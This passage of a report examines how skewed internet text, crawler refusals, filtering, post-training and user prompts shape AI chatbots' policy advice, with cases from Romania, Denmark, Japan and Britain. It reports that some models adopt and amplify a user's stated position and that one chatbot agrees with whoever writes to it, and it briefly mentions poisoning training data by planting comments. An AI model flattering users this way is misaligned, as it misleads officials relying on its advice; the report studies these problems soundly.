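# How Skewed Internet Text Shapes the Policy Advice of AI Systems

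## How public opinion becomes training text and then policy advice

Politicians and officials now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok policy questions. These chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained to predict text. Most of a model's information about public opinion comes from its training corpus, the text it learns from, and most of that text comes from the internet. Some people write far more online than others, and governments and parties publish a great deal to persuade. The mix of opinions in the corpus can therefore differ from the mix in the population, and the difference can carry over into the model's advice.

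Such consultations are now common. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told an interviewer in August 2025 that he often turned to AI tools for a "second opinion". US Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about public health insurance while driving across Alabama, according to The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT as Congress Ramps Up*, and Representative Mike Flood, while working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes.

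In December 2025, during an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk, Donald Trump reportedly asked Musk's chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. A few weeks later, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured him. This account rests on press reports and appears in a letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) telling the White House to preserve its chatbot records. The letter is partisan, and *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) points out that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation.

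Grok's answer might have rested on polls taken inside Venezuela, posts by Venezuelans who had left, American newspapers, or statements from either government. These sources may disagree, and the wording of the answer doesn't show which of them influenced it most. The answer may also have been right, since skewed text can still produce a true statement. Detecting skew therefore requires tracing how the population's opinions reached the answer.

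### From the population to the corpus

Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 oppose a policy and 40 support it. Each opponent writes one post and each supporter writes five. The opponents produce 60 posts and the supporters 200, so about 77% of the posts support a policy that most people oppose. Even if supporters averaged only 1.5 posts each, the two sides would produce the same number, which is enough to hide the majority. The views of people who write nothing are missing from the text, however many of them there are.

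Only part of what people post reaches a training corpus. Developers gather web text with crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, and site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined these files for 3,668 news outlets. Among politically neutral outlets, 58% refused OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. Centrist reporting can therefore make up a smaller share of training text. Some publishers make exceptions for companies that license their content. Le Monde and The Washington Post, for example, have licensing deals with OpenAI and allow its crawlers but refuse others. Outsiders can also add text to pages they do not own, since crawlers may collect what people write in public discussion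 sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined this as a means of attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

Many developers train on cleaned versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. Cleaning usually means deleting duplicates and page boilerplate. Some filters also delete text their designers consider undesirable, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recount that such rules have disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. Deleting duplicates can reduce the weight of a campaign whose members all paste the same letter, but more of the letters are likely to survive if each member rewords theirs.

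The invented policy shows how far these steps could move the balance, each applied separately to the original 260 posts.

| What happens to the posts | Supporting | Opposing | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them reach the corpus | 200 | 60 | 77% |
| Crawlers miss half of the opponents' posts | 200 | 30 | 87% |
| Crawlers miss half of the supporters' posts | 100 | 60 | 63% |
| A filter deletes 120 supporting posts as duplicates | 80 | 60 | 57% |

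To restore the true 40%, a filter would have to remove 160 of the supporters' posts and none of the opponents'. Real filters are unlikely to do that. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared separately built corpora and found that curation left the political direction of the text unchanged, though it shifted the strength of support or opposition on some issues.

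### From the corpus to an answer

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. This is repeated over an enormous quantity of text, and patterns that recur affect the model more. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) measured this effect for facts. It tested successive snapshots of OLMo, an open model, and found that the more often a fact appeared in the corpus, the more likely the model was to recall it. Opinions may not follow the same curve, but the procedure uses only the text in the corpus and takes no account of how many people hold a view.

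This stage produces a base model. If the model copied its corpus perfectly, it would continue a neutral opening sentence about the invented policy in favour of the policy about 77% of the time. A different opening, such as the name of a newspaper known to oppose the policy, would change that proportion, because the model predicts what comes next from the text before it. If the corpus also contained a news report of a poll showing the true split of 60 to 40, the model could correctly state what the public thinks and still lean the other way when asked what to do.

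Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. Developers often first build a reward model, a second program that learns to score answers as the human judges would. Post-training therefore gives a fairly small group of people a great deal of influence. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) say a model's opinions can come from the crowdworkers who give feedback and the model's designers, as well as the internet users who wrote the corpus. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines the scores of reward models directly to find out whose opinions they favour.

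The models that Santurkar and colleagues tested are long out of date, but they show how tuning on human feedback can shift the opinions in a model's answers. The tuned models' answers were closer than the base models' to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, and less representative of the general public, according to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same research. Some tuned models also almost never expressed the minority view, and one OpenAI model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The same effect would turn 77% support in the training text into near-unanimity in the answers. The training data for this stage can also have its own slant. In the one model family for which Ceron and colleagues had both pretraining and post-training data, the post-training sets contained less political text than the pretraining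 corpus, but that text was more one-sided.

Many chatbots also use retrieval, looking up web pages or documents while answering instead of relying on training alone. A view that was rare in the training corpus can then gain weight because a search happens to return a page that expresses it. The pages available for retrieval also differ from those available for training. By Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's count, about 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully block OpenAI's training crawler, while 6.5% block the one that fetches pages in response to a user's request. Governments have an interest in what the search finds. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and examines how retrieving from such outlets affects models' answers. On a question about Maduro, pages from a Venezuelan state broadcaster would presumably support quite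 different replies from pages from a newspaper run by exiles.

The user's prompt is the last influence on the advice, and it can outweigh all the earlier ones. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on contested questions. On public policy, three adopted and amplified the user's position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. An official who opens with "I am inclined to back this" may get back mainly his or her own opinion in better words. Even when the request is neutral, the model still has to choose what to include. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* gives the example of an official who asks for a summary of a complex policy area. The summary includes some considerations and leaves out others, and that choice can matter even if the summary makes no recommendation.

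### Why more text of the same kind does not help

A larger corpus will not correct the imbalance if the extra text comes from the same sorts of people in the same proportions. Ten groups like the first would write 2,000 supporting posts and 600 opposing ones, so 77% of the posts would still be supportive.

Survey statisticians have worked this out in detail. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. By May 2021 a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 per wave was 14 points too high. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people came within roughly 4 points. At its worst the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random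 sample of 10 people would have been. The reason lies in an identity for the error of a sample average:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here $N$ is the size of the population, $n$ the size of the sample, and $\sigma$ the spread of opinion in the population. The term $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's view and whether the survey records that person. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ very close to zero. Without random sampling, even a tiny $\rho$ causes a large error in the survey's estimate when the population is large.

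The identity treats each person as either recorded or absent. For web text, it is more natural to weight people by how much they write. The middle term then becomes the standard deviation of writing volume divided by its average, and $\rho$ becomes the correlation between volume and view. In the invented example, $\rho$ is 1 because every supporter writes five posts and every opponent writes one. Writing volume has a standard deviation of about 1.96 posts and an average of 2.6, which gives a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying this by the standard deviation of opinion, 0.49, gives 0.37, the gap between supporters' 40% share of people and their 77% share of posts. If everyone wrote twice as much, the standard deviation and average of volume would both double, so the error would not change.

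That example has the strongest correlation possible, but a far weaker one can ruin a large sample. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a survey of 60,000 Americans from the 2024 presidential election, in which the correlation between taking part and voting for Trump averaged about −0.0044 across the states. The 4,222 respondents in Texas predicted his vote share about as accurately as 19 randomly chosen people would have. Chooi then more than halved the typical error, which extra respondents could not have done, by applying what the 2016 election had shown about who was missing from the same survey. Most policy questions have no election result that could be used to correct a web corpus in this way.

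*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the designers of one of the criticised surveys, agrees that big surveys do not solve every problem. But it objects that the correlation leaves out errors other than sampling bias, and that no single number can sum up how well a survey suits every purpose. This caution applies even more to language models. A model is not an average of the posts it learned from, so the arithmetic describes the training text but does not predict any particular answer.

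### Web text and collected comments

Some systems work on a specific collection of comments. GZERO Media's *Britain's AI test-drive* reported that Rishi Sunak's government in Britain had announced a trial in which a government-licensed version of ChatGPT and various open-source tools would analyse comments on policy documents. The imbalance here comes from who chose to respond, and officials have a better chance of correcting it. If the 260 posts were named submissions, staff could see that 200 came from 40 people and count each person once. They could also seek views from people who had not responded. Nobody can do that for a general web corpus, whose authors are mostly unknown. One system can still have both problems, because the model that sorts the comments was trained on web text and may group or summarise them with a slant that the comments do not have.

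### Three yardsticks

Calling an answer biased requires something to compare it with. Researchers use a poll of the population, equal treatment of the competing sides, and expert evidence.

Suppose the invented policy is a charge for driving into a city centre, and good studies agree that it reduces traffic. A model might advise the mayor to drop the charge because most residents oppose it. That answer fits the poll, but it fails equal treatment because it omits the supporters' case, and it ignores the studies. Another answer might give each side the same space and present the claims that the charge does and does not reduce traffic as equally credible. That answer passes on equal treatment, but it omits the 60 to 40 split and misleads the mayor about the evidence.

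Each standard has problems. Matching a poll requires choosing which population to match, and no answer can match both Democrats and Republicans on a subject that divides them. Santurkar and colleagues, who compare models with American polls, warn that matching the public exactly may not be desirable.

Equal treatment is hard to define. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no neutral point exists, because a moderate view is also a political position and silence favours the stronger side. One approximation they recommend is "reasonable pluralism", which means presenting all reasonable viewpoints, but somebody must then decide which viewpoints are reasonable. It can also make weak claims seem more credible than they are, and when one side has worse information than the other, balance may require including it. *Embracing Contradiction*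 (2025) adds the philosopher John Rawls's point that neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects are different things, and that no system can achieve all three together.

Expert evidence suits questions about what a policy does, but the mayor cannot use it to determine how many minutes of saved travel justify a given cost to drivers. Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans would react. A sound survey of Venezuelans would have been the right check on the answer, though no poll could have settled whether to send troops.

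### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study this process by examining training text, model output, or both. Some count the stances in training corpora (consistent support for or opposition to a policy) and check whether models' answers lean the same way. Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two but caution that it does not establish cause. Experiments that change only the training text can establish cause, at least for the models and texts they use. Other studies compare models' answers with polls, have models answer or vote in place of real people, or have them work on budgets and bills. These studies can reveal a lean but not which step produced it. Audits of advice, including the party recommendations that chatbots give during real elections, come closest to what a voter or an official sees, but a recommendation alone does not show that anyone followed it.

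## AI advisers and parties built on public comment

Politicians in several countries, including Romania, Denmark, Japan and Britain, have used AI to turn public comments or party texts into policy advice and platforms.

These systems can go wrong in two ways. The people who comment may hold different opinions from the population, or the software may misreport what they wrote. In the previous section's invented example, support for the policy was 77% in the posts and 40% in the population. Software that accurately reported the 77% would have misled an official who wanted to know what the public thinks, and software that wrongly reported 50% would have come closer to the true figure.

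### Romania's ION

In March 2023 Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, introduced an "honorary adviser" called ION to his cabinet. ION was a mirror-like screen that showed text and sometimes a face, and spoke in a calm voice. bne IntelliNews reported that Ciucă wrote on Facebook that ION would collect Romanians' opinions "from the public space" so that the government could consult them at any time. The project's website read, "I will be present at government meetings on your behalf," according to RFE/RL.

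People could write to ION on the website or add the tag "we are ION" to posts on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram, according to *Deep (Learning) State*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The developers also planned to scan social media for popular topics and for positive or negative reactions to events. Humans.ai, the company behind ION, said in *ION*, its application for support from the MIT Solve programme, that the software sorted messages into themes, ranked the themes and displayed them to officials on a dashboard.

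Khatsenkova, in *Romania's prime minister has hired the world's first AI government adviser*, quoted Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who objected that the government seemed to be treating social media as the public, although not everyone uses it and people who post regularly would have more influence. Humans.ai's own figures support him. Its application lists about 9.9 million social media users in Romania, while ION was supposed to let officials communicate with 19 million citizens, so roughly half of those citizens apparently had no account. Many people with accounts also never post about politics. The company hoped to reach older people through a physical ION device in parks, schools and underground stations, but did not say how many used it. ION's terms of use, *Termeni si Conditii* (2023), also restricted the website to adults.

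Bots were another worry. A few months before the launch, fake accounts in Poland had amplified anti-Ukrainian hashtags on Twitter, creating the impression of massive opposition to refugees. ION's software would have counted such accounts as Romanian citizens unless it could recognise them. Shrishak thought officials should at most use ION for feedback on policies already in force. That would lower the stakes, but a group that wants to end a policy has just as much reason to flood ION with comments.

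ION seems to have delivered much less than the launch suggested. Its coordinator, the computer scientist Nicu Sebe, later revealed that somebody had played recorded replies during the conversation with Ciucă, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's AI government advisor ION received half a million messages since release* (2023). The research ministry announced over half a million messages after ten days. Its total for the first month was 750,000 messages and tags, according to *AI gov't adviser ION receives 750k messages, over 2.5 million visits* (Mirea, 2023). Neither figure measures how many people wrote the messages. The main topics included familiar concerns such as education, hospitals, low pay and pensions, and people in Bucharest complained about traffic.

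ION was also a publicity project. The advertising agency McCann Romania developed it with Humans.ai, and LBB's *How Did an AI Get an Official Job in the Romanian Government?* (2023) reports that its first public appearance brought free media coverage worth more than €3 million. About a year after the launch, Humans.ai reported five million interactions and said that two successive governments had used ION continuously, but it still called the project a pilot and named no policy that resulted from it. *The Blockchain of AIs*, a promotional page from the company, mentions briefings that "shaped national policy decisions", again without an example. A mock-up of ION's screen on the same page shows 47 connected ministries, far more than Romania has.

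ION has probably stopped running, although the Romanian government does not seem to have announced its end. An OECD database entry, *ION* (2025), listed it as active in September 2025, based on information from Romania's national contact point. But Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Project Ion* (2025), last modified in July 2026, lists it as "Stagnant or on pause", and Humans.ai now writes about it in the past tense. When a senator asked about AI plans in September 2023, Romania's Ministry of Research, Innovation and Digitisation described a new AI committee and a national strategy but did not mention ION. That omission is weak evidence, because the question concerned future plans.

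### Denmark's Synthetic Party

In 2022 the artist collective Computer Lars and the art association Life with Artificials founded the Synthetic Party in Denmark. They used a language model to generate the party's programme from texts they had collected from more than 200 Danish fringe parties active since 1970. The party's figurehead was Leader Lars, a chatbot they ran on Discord. The party claimed to represent the 15 to 20% of Danes who do not vote in parliamentary elections.

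The texts are a poor source for that claim. Founding a party takes far more political commitment than voting does, so the people who wrote these programmes were much more politically committed than non-voters are. Some were far-right activists and some were joking (one of the parties was called the Vodka Party). Non-voters may abstain because they are ill, content, bored or distrustful, and we can't learn which from a fringe party's programme. Many of them might agree with the programme anyway, but somebody would have to poll non-voters and compare their answers with it to find out.

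The chatbot adds another source of skew. Leader Lars tends to agree with whoever is writing to it, and the party's makers treat whatever people prompt it to say as policy. Foreigners who cannot vote in Denmark could take part through the Discord server, which had 29 members in spring 2024. A few talkative users could therefore have had more influence on the chatbot's positions than the 200 parties.

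The party needed declarations of support from 20,000 voters to get on the ballot for parliament. Its founder, Asker Bryld Staunæs, reported 21 in a talk announcement (Aarhus University, *CLAI talks*, 2023), and by the following spring the total was 10. Staunæs does not regard this as a failure. He writes that the party "cannot aim to convert non-voters into voters" and that its theory of representation does not depend on electoral results. The low count therefore does not refute the theory, but no election could support it either.

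The founders present the project as art and as research into political representation, and it makes more sense that way. Staunæs counts over 500 media citations, and the founders later planned a 2025 summit with similar projects from other countries, including an "AI mayor" from Japan. None of this gives politicians a reason to believe that the party's programme represents the views of Danish non-voters.

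### Broad listening in Japan

Japanese politicians have gone further in connecting such tools to real parties. They use AI to collect and group large numbers of public comments, a practice they call broad listening. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer who became a politician, is its best-known advocate. *Interview with Takahiro Yasuno! Digital Democracy* (2025), a machine-translated summary that gets his name wrong, lists social media, YouTube, emails and phone calls as possible sources of comments. It argues that politicians already hear from people who organise petitions or request a meeting, and that AI lets them hear from others whose opinions would otherwise go unnoticed online.

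The volume of comments can grow enormously. The Japan Innovation Party (Nippon Ishin no Kai) reportedly gathered roughly 300,000 submissions, while an earlier suggestion box for the party drew 232 comments in the last weeks of 2022, according to *「政策目安箱」定期レポート（2022年11月〜12月）*, a report the company PoliPoli prepared for the party. The effect of the submissions is much less clear. In a July 2025 election bulletin, the party promised to raise take-home pay by 60,000 yen a year through lower social insurance premiums, and to review insurance cover for compresses, stomach remedies and cold medicines. These promises don't show that the comments influenced the party, because a party that already wanted lower premiums could have made them anyway.

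Local governments use the method too. Hiroshima Prefecture's *ＡＩ技術を活用したアンケート結果について* describes a five-week survey in 2025 that received about 3,000 comments. The prefecture advertised the survey through social media and asked how digital technology could improve work, daily life and public services. Respondents suggested AI for office work, simpler administrative procedures and digital health care. Residents who dislike dealing with the government online were less likely to see the advertisements, and the question invited ideas for more digital services.

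Anno's own party, Team Mirai, has published more detail about its methods. He first tried them in 2024, when he ran for governor of Tokyo as an independent and came fifth of 56 candidates. He put his manifesto on GitHub, a site where software developers propose changes to each other's code, and invited the public to edit it. He accepted 87 changes, some of them technical. For the party's later manifesto, his team added a chatbot that discusses people's ideas with them and files the proposals for them. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that the party accepted 348 of the roughly 9,700 suggestions it received for that manifesto.

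The chatbot filed 98% of those suggestions but only 190 of the 348 that the party accepted. The party therefore accepted about 2% of the chatbot's roughly 9,500 proposals, compared with 158 of the 200 or so that arrived by other routes. Many of the latter may have been technical corrections, or edits by people close to the party. The chatbot made it much easier to propose a change, but most of the new proposals had no effect on the text. Anno makes the final decision and remains accountable for the manifesto, which is not an average of what people sent in.

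Team Mirai also uses AI to interview people. The party chooses a topic and posts a link on social media, and the software asks people follow-up questions about their answers. By early December 2025 it had carried out over 8,200 interviews, lasting about 5,000 hours in total. Nearly a third of that time was spent on a bill to reduce the size of the Diet, Japan's parliament. In one forty-minute session, the software asked a supporter of the cut how they would feel if it applied to the seats filled by proportional representation. The respondent did not want to discuss such details and insisted that the Diet had to show it was capable of reform. An ordinary poll would have recorded the respondent's support for the cut but not the reason for it.

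An AI summary reduced more than 36,000 messages about that bill to thirteen findings, with citations to individual interviews. The citations let a reader check whether a finding matches what somebody wrote, but they don't show which opinions the summary left out. The interviews averaged about 37 minutes, but Schneier and Sanders say most were short, so a minority of long sessions must account for much of the total time.

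Before the election of February 2026, the party collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions through another app. While the major parties promised to cut the national sales tax, Team Mirai reviewed dozens of public suggestions on the issue and proposed keeping the tax unchanged and offering a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions instead. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, from Schneier on Security, reports that the party won nearly four million votes and eleven seats. It did so even though chatbots under-recommended it to voters, as a later section describes. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party has since agreed to use two of Team Mirai's tools, one that explains bills and one that publishes political finances, but this does not commit it to broad listening.

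### Wider reach and self-selection

Defenders of these methods have a reasonable case. Petitions and meetings favour organised groups, and written consultations favour people who can write a policy argument. An AI interviewer can explain the subject and help people put their opinions into words at any time of day. Team Mirai also appealed to unaffiliated voters, winning 11% of their proportional votes, nearly twice its share among all voters.

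However, those figures describe the party's voters, and the people who gave interviews or edited the manifesto may differ from them. Team Mirai's support is strongest among young people in cities. Its volunteer app, Action Board, awards points for putting up posters, reposting the party's content and making policy suggestions. By late November 2025, more than 19,000 users had logged over 240,000 actions. The points give committed supporters, but not other citizens, an extra reason to send in suggestions. The vaccine surveys in the previous section showed that collecting more responses doesn't remove this kind of bias.

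Anno accepts much of this criticism. He told Schneier and Sanders that a self-selecting group might be using the tools and that the AI might represent their comments incompletely. He therefore uses the comments to discover a range of views and does not count them as votes. In July 2024, for example, one GitHub user suggested public funding for a vaccine that pregnant women can take against RSV, a respiratory virus. Anno added the proposal to his platform within a day. He could judge it on its merits regardless of how many people had the same idea.

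This answer is convincing for proposals of that kind. It is less convincing when a politician wants to know whether people would accept a higher tax or a smaller parliament, because that depends on how many people agree. A search for a range of views can also miss opinions that are common only among people who never take part. This is a smaller problem for Team Mirai than for a ministry, because voters do not expect a party to give equal weight to people who would never vote for it, whereas a ministry's rules apply to everyone.

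### Britain's Consult

The British government runs hundreds of public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors traditionally read a sample, agree on a list of themes and then assign every response to one or more of them. A government team, the Incubator for AI, built a tool called Consult to do most of this work. It proposes themes based on all the responses, and officials add, remove or edit themes before a language model assigns the responses to them. Officials can see how often each theme occurs and open the original responses.

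The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the last step on a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions about disability benefits and employment support. A group of 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose) with recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found):

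$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a reviewer thinks a response is about cost and health, and Consult assigns only cost. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so the score is about 0.67. The team averaged these scores over the responses.

| Answers | Comparison | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000, first phase | One reviewer with another | 65% | 0.710 |
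| 70,738, second phase | Consult with one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| 3,400, after the consultation closed | Consult with one reviewer | 73% | 0.849 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other. The scores support this, but the design favoured Consult. Reviewers saw its themes already ticked and decided whether to change them. The median check took 19 seconds, and a busy reviewer may leave a plausible tick alone. The two main scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between.

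An annex gives more reason for caution. It covers responses submitted through a campaign on an outside website, which Consult also processed. In the first phase, Consult's scores against the two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' agreement with each other. In the second phase, its score rose to about 0.86. The rise might be due to better themes, or to reviewers leaving more of Consult's ticks in place. A fairer test would have had people choose the themes before they saw Consult's choices.

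The tool did better at ranking the main concerns, which is mostly what officials want to know. Reviewers' corrections moved a theme by half a place on average, and only 4 of 140 themes moved more than two places. This calculation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question. That is sensible for ranking common concerns, but it would be a bad way to find something like Anno's vaccine suggestion, which might appear only once. Reviewers also added nearly three times as many themes as they removed, so Consult's typical mistake was to overlook part of a response.

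Consult scored 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged, according to the government page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* examines a second tool for the same kind of work. DSIT, the British science and technology department, describes Consult's output as a first stage that analysts should follow with deeper work. The government has also said it will use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response, though they will still review the themes and how Consult sorts responses into them.

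### Who answered the consultation

The disability benefits evaluation included a test for bias. Consult's average score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for people who did not. Reviewers found that the list of themes failed to cover about 4.4% of answers from each group. This is good evidence that the software handled the two groups' responses alike. But both figures cover only people who responded, so they would not show whether thousands of others had been too ill to do so.

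Members of the public noticed this gap. For its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), the innovation charity Nesta had 144 people discuss Consult in small groups. Two-thirds agreed that it would benefit the consultation process, but participants worried about how few people public consultations reach. Few had known much about consultations themselves, and one said that "only the savvy people would know" about them. Nesta advised departments to monitor how many people respond and how diverse the responses are, which the F1 score cannot measure.

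Organised campaigns are harder to judge than missing respondents. The campaign in the disability consultation asked people how losing PIP, a disability benefit, would affect them or someone they cared for. That question tends to draw accounts of harm, but the accounts may be true, and the people most affected by a policy have good reason to organise. Discarding their responses would exclude their views, but mixing those responses with the rest unlabelled could make the consultation look like a poll that the campaign had won. The Incubator for AI analysed the campaign responses separately, so officials could read them without confusing them with the other responses.

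This only works when officials can recognise a campaign. Anyone can now ask a chatbot for a thousand differently worded letters, and grouping them by theme would make them look like a widespread concern. Checking identities would help, but it would put off people who fear exposure or lack the right documents. Team Mirai publishes its interviews anonymously, which protects respondents but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether one person gave fifty of them. Mass-produced letters could also end up in future training corpora, and a later section covers experiments with planted text. Over 75% of Nesta's participants were still concerned about manipulation of the model after hearing what the developers planned to do about it.

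### Whether the comments changed policy

None of these cases clearly shows whether a politician would have decided differently without the comments. The vaccine suggestion comes closest, because GitHub recorded both the proposal and the change to Anno's platform. Schneier and Sanders add that the funding later became national policy, but Anno had lost the Tokyo election, and health officials could have adopted the vaccine for reasons unrelated to him. Team Mirai's position on the sales tax might have come from the public's suggestions, Anno's own views or both. A draft published before the comments came in would help show which.

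A case report also cannot show how far the commenters differ from everyone else. For the bill to shrink the Diet, measuring the difference would require asking a random sample of Japanese adults the same interview questions at about the same time. Published accounts also tend to favor successes. Founders, vendors and sympathetic observers wrote most of the accounts of ION, the Synthetic Party and Team Mirai. For instance, Schneier and Sanders call Anno's party a vanguard of the movement to improve democracy with AI. A town council that tried the same tools and gave up would be much less likely to appear in print.

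These reports contain little evidence about the models' political leanings. One of Nesta's participants wanted assurance that Consult's model was "not either right or left leaning". The disability evaluation compared people by health, not by political opinion. A suitable test would give Consult equally clear comments for and against the same benefit cut and check whether it missed more points from one side.

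## Who writes online and what the training data contain

The people who wrote the text in a general web corpus selected themselves, much like the people who sent suggestions to Team Mirai, but nobody kept a list of the web writers. Researchers therefore have to estimate who they are from surveys about online posting, or examine the text instead.

### Who posts about politics

*Politics is actually a lot more moderate than social media makes it seem* (Deseret News, January 2022) reported a Pew Research Center finding that 70% of Americans rarely or never posted about political or social issues. People with moderate views were more reluctant to post than others. A third of those who rarely or never posted worried that somebody would use their posts against them.

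At the other end, a few people post very often. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) cites a Pew figure that the most active 10% of X users post more than five times a day, and a 2025 Morning Consult survey in which 33% of American social media users posted at least daily. Young adults contribute less of this text than one might expect. According to Morning Consult, only 18% of Gen Z adults post daily on their favourite platform, which ties them with political independents as the least active of ten groups. Pew Research Center found that younger adults engage with news online more than older ones, but often by liking a story or sharing it privately. Likes and private shares leave little text for a crawler to collect.

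*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on whether heavy posters also hold different opinions. It uses the American National Election Studies, which surveyed several thousand citizens around each of the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Respondents rated how warmly they felt towards each party, and Törnberg used the gap between the two ratings to measure partisan hostility. On both Facebook and X, people with a larger gap posted about politics more often. Political posting fell in every group between 2020 and 2024, but its link with hostility became stronger, especially on X.

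Heavy posters differ from other people at least in how strongly they hold their opinions. Which party they favour depends on the platform and the year. When Törnberg weighted X users by how often they posted, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in 2020. By 2024 Republicans had a modest lead, although slightly more of the platform's users still voted Democratic, because Democrats kept visiting the site but posted much less. Posts collected from the same site four years apart could therefore lean in opposite directions even if the country's opinions hadn't changed.

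These weights are rough. Respondents reported their own posting, and Törnberg counted the most frequent posters ten times as heavily as the least frequent. The real difference is probably larger, since someone who posts five times a day writes more than 1,800 posts a year. The survey also excluded non-citizens and asked only about posting on Facebook and X.

For Pew's *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*, Shearer, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 5,393 adults into four groups by 19 kinds of activity, such as volunteering, contacting officials and following the news. The most active group, 9% of adults, is better educated than the public (53% have a degree, compared with 35%) and more ideological. Liberal Democrats make up 35% of the group and 20% of all adults, while conservative Republicans make up 32% of the group and 26% of all adults. Moderates in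 the two parties make up only 31% of the group, compared with 44% of adults. Another 31% of Americans follow the news closely and talk about it in private chats but seldom comment in public. The most active group probably writes more than its share of political text, but the survey didn't count posts, so it can't show how much more.

If people with strong views on both sides write more than everyone else, online text can misrepresent the public without leaning either way. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 strongly support a policy, 20 strongly oppose it, and 60 have mixed views. Those with strong views write five posts each and the others write one. The 60 people with mixed views produce only 23% of the posts. Support and opposition are still equal, so a researcher who measured only the balance between them would find nothing wrong. But a model trained on those posts could describe the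 public as much more divided than it is.

### From posts to a corpus

Social media posts make up only part of a web corpus, possibly a small part. According to Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025), the platforms American adults use most are YouTube (84%), Facebook (71%) and Instagram (50%), and YouTube and Instagram mainly carry video and pictures. Ceron and colleagues list the main datasets behind seven open models. These include Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and many collections of web pages, but no collection of Facebook or X posts. The list does include Reddit, as a source for the model Falcon2. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, highly educated and Democratic, according to Törnberg. Journalists, bloggers and Wikipedia editors wrote much of the remaining text, and surveys of social media use provide little information about them.

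Filters then favour some of these writers over others. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the builders of C4, a widely used cleaned corpus, removed pages using lists of unwanted websites and offensive words. The English part of C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, including The New York Times. A word list works regardless of the point a writer is making, so an angry resident's post about a cancelled bus route may disappear because of one swear word, while a newspaper editorial about the same route stays in. The review notes that more than half of the documents in several popular collections have at least one duplicate. If nobody removes the copies, a news agency story that fifty papers reprinted can count fifty times.

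C4's multilingual version covers 101 languages, but many have far too little text, and the text they do have contains more errors and junk than the English part. A Danish or Romanian official who asks about local opinion may get an answer shaped partly by what people wrote in English. Most corpus studies cannot detect this influence because they examine only English text.

Training data also lose some articles because news sites refuse crawlers, and politically neutral outlets refuse far more often than the others (see the first section). If neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets published equal numbers of articles, neutral outlets would supply 19% of the articles OpenAI's training crawler could collect, instead of a third, and right-leaning outlets would supply the most, about 44%. Actual corpora differ from this estimate because outlets vary enormously in size and developers may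 still have pages collected before the refusals. The refusals alone would make a corpus lean further right than the news as published, but the corpora that researchers have measured lean left.

### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

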